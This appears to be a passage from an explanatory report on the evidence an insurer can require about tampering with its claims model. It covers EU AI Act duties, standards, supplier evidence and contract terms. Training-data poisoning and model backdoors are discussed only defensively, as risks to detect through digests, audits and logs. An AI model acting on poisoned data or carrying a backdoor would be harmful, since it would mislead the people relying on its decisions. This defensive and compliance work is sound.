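If the bought text filter changed, the insurer would instead start by finding out whether the change happened on its own side of the service or on AWS's. AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers handle those on their own side, according to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*. If the log contains an edit from one of the insurer's accounts, the operations manager has to explain it. If the settings are unchanged but the test texts start giving different results, the insurer would send AWS the results, ask whether it has replaced the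 classifier, and refer more claims to people until AWS answers.

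## What do laws, standards and contracts require as evidence?

An insurer that uses a model only to recommend which claims to pay probably has no duty under the EU AI Act to check it for tampering. The Act's rules on poisoning cover only high-risk systems, and they don't apply until December 2027. The insurer will therefore have to get most of its evidence by requiring it in contracts.

### Duties for high-risk systems

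The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts most of its duties on a system's provider, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market or into use. A system is high-risk if it has a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as pricing health insurance, or is a safety component of certain regulated products (Annex I).

*Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data. These must cover where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article doesn't mention digests, signatures or tampering. A signed record of each cleaning step would be good evidence of compliance, but a regulator might also accept an ordinary written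 procedure.

*Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The insurer's base model would be such a component. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outside intruder better than a dishonest employee. But the sentence on poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker is, so a careful provider would plan for both.

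Article 15 doesn't require a specific detection rate, so a provider can't be sure in advance which checks a regulator will consider enough. Leaving the rate out is reasonable, because no provider could prove that its model has no backdoor. Article 15 applies to the whole system, so a safeguard outside the model, such as a payment limit, should count towards compliance.

Companies that sell software can also comply with Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires regulators to treat a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions.

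### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
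| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including Articles 10 and 15 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, but the Regulation says "significant changes in their designs". It is unclear from either phrase whether retraining on new records counts. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigns, even ones that would make tampering easier to detect.

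### Is the claims model high-risk?

Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, as the pensions industry body PensionsEurope (2026) notes in a consultation response. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

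The law firm William Fry says that, under the draft, a system used solely for claims management is not in this insurance category. The insurer's model appears to be one. Later using it to set health premiums would make it high-risk, even if it also helped to detect fraud.

### When a customer becomes a provider

A company that buys a finished system can take on the provider's duties by changing it. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, this happens in three situations:

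- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to set health premiums.

If the insurer's claims system ever became high-risk, the insurer would be its provider from the start, whether or not this list covers it. The insurer built the system itself from a downloaded model, and the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use.

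What counts as a "substantial" modification matters a lot to companies that do modify a bought system. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE.

When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider has to help. Under the Omnibus, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the original provider doesn't have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore avoid the duty by including this restriction in its terms, so customers should check for it before they buy.

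Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free. The article does not specify how a company that downloads such a model from a public hub should get an agreement from its maker. The Omnibus made breaches of either duty punishable by fines, so makers of open-weight models have a reason to resolve this before December 2027.

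Fine-tuning could also make the customer the provider of a new general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test with a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. The insurer's fine-tuning is far below that threshold. If each claim is 500 tokens long, one pass through 100,000 claims is 50 million tokens. For a base model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about 0.0005% of the original computation.

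### Voluntary standards

A company can ignore a voluntary standard unless a contract or a law makes it binding. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. The provider may comply in some other way instead.

Some voluntary documents, including the ETSI standard with its rule on supplying digests, call for the kind of evidence the insurer wants. NIST's 2024 practices for developing generative AI also recommend that developers publish digests or signatures for their models and check training data for poisoning and tampering before using it. NIST's better-known AI Risk Management Framework describes what governance should achieve, so a supplier's claim to follow it is weak evidence that anyone has checked a file.

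The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security controls with instructions for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits. An independent assessment should take place at least once a year, cover the customer's own pipeline and settings, and be free from the influence of the people who run the system. Several other items bear on tampering:

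- whether someone assesses outside models and data sources before the customer uses them
- whether the customer stores prompts and fine-tuning settings under version control
- whether it reviews vendors' changes, such as new model versions, and can roll them back
- whether vendors must prove that they have fixed a problem
- whether someone formally accepts the risk when a fix has to wait

Most of these items concern whether a procedure exists, so an insurer could pass by showing the auditor a rollback plan it has never tried. The insurer would learn more if the auditor picked a release at random, recomputed the digests of its files and asked staff to restore the previous version. The guidelines are written for organisations that use AI services, but the insurer also trains a model, so its auditor should add the matrix's controls for model providers.

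### Evidence to ask for

An appendix to CoSAI's framework suggests the minimum evidence for each type of vendor. A model provider should supply a model card, documentation of its training data, bias evaluations, a software bill of materials and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack the model. A cloud provider should supply a summary of its penetration tests, commitments on incident response and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether security controls worked over a period of time.

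This minimum isn't enough to detect tampering, because a model provider could meet it without giving the insurer any digests to compare with its files. The appendix lists signed build records among the key documents for model providers, but not as part of the minimum. An AI-BOM lists datasets, but a software bill of materials doesn't have to. Data suppliers have no entry, so the insurer has to write its own list for the firm that types up its paper claims.

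It should ask its suppliers for the items below. Some of them it can check for itself, at least in part.

| Evidence | What the insurer can verify | What remains the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digests | Who signed them, and whether the files match | That the files were sound when signed |
| AI-BOM | Whether the listed digests match the files it received | That the list is complete, and that the unseen datasets are the real ones |
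| Data-source records | A sample, if it can get the originals | Everything about data it can't see |
| Scan results with error rates | The result, by running the same tool on the same files | Error rates measured on a private test set |
| Notice of changes | Whether its own copy has changed | That a hosted service hasn't changed without notice |
| SOC 2 report | Who the auditor was, and which services and dates the report covers | The auditor's findings |
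| Red-team results | Any test it can repeat on the same version | Tests whose prompts the supplier keeps private |

A supplier's signed assertion that it screened its data can still be useful, because the insurer can rely on it in a dispute if it turns out to be false. The assertion has to be specific, with a named tool, a date and the digest of the scanned file, so that an investigator can check it. A general claim such as "We scan all data for poisoning" is hard to disprove.

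Scan reports need the most detail. "No threats found" means little without the scanner's error rates, and those rates vary with the test files, as Ali and Case's comparison showed. The insurer should ask for the tool's version and settings, how many clean and malicious files the supplier tested it on, and how many of each it misclassified.

The AI Act gives the insurer some information about the base model. It requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model under an open licence. A summary can show that the maker used a public web crawl, but not whether the crawl contained poisoned pages.

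### Contract terms for when someone finds tampering

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers' contracts with technology suppliers to cover data integrity and the supplier's help after an incident, provided free or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the insurer the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The Act doesn't require these terms to mention training data or model weights, so the insurer should add them.

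A supplier should have to notify the insurer as soon as it reasonably suspects tampering. If it has to report only confirmed tampering, it can investigate for weeks while the insurer keeps paying claims. The contract could require a first notice within 24 hours, followed by the digests and delivery dates of the affected files. The insurer can then search its training records for every model that used those files.

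The insurer will also need the supplier's logs to find out who changed what. Backdoors can go unnoticed for a long time, and a supplier that deletes its access logs after 90 days will have none left for a problem the insurer discovers after six months. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's own logs to be kept for at least six months, but that may also be too short. A better rule is to keep the logs of each delivery for as long as any model trained on it is in use.

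The same rule works for old versions of the files, because the insurer needs the earlier copy to see what an altered record contained before the change. Claims records contain personal data, so the contract also needs a date by which the supplier must delete them. If the supplier hosts a model or filter, it should keep the previous version running for a while after each update so the insurer can compare the two and switch back.

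The expense of retraining goes beyond computer time. Suppose the insurer finds that a typist altered some of the supplier's 20,000 records. Checking them all against the paper originals, at two minutes each, would take one person nearly 17 weeks. The insurer would then have to retrain and retest the model, and re-examine the claims that the old model decided. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to its typing fee, the insurer will pay most of these costs. The contract should therefore list them and set a liability limit that could realistically cover them.

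When a record has been altered, signed digests help to settle who pays. If the record in the supplier's signed delivery differs from the paper original, the error arose before delivery. If it matches, somebody changed the record later, and the supplier can use its signature to show that it wasn't responsible.

None of this helps with a base model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which IBM uses for its Granite models. The licence offers no warranty and excludes the contributors' liability for most damages, including those from computer failure. It does not oblige them to report tampering, keep logs or preserve old versions. Anyone who redistributes the model may sell their own warranty, so the insurer could look for a distributor willing to do so. Otherwise the insurer has to keep its own copy of the model, follow the maker's announcements and set aside money for retraining.
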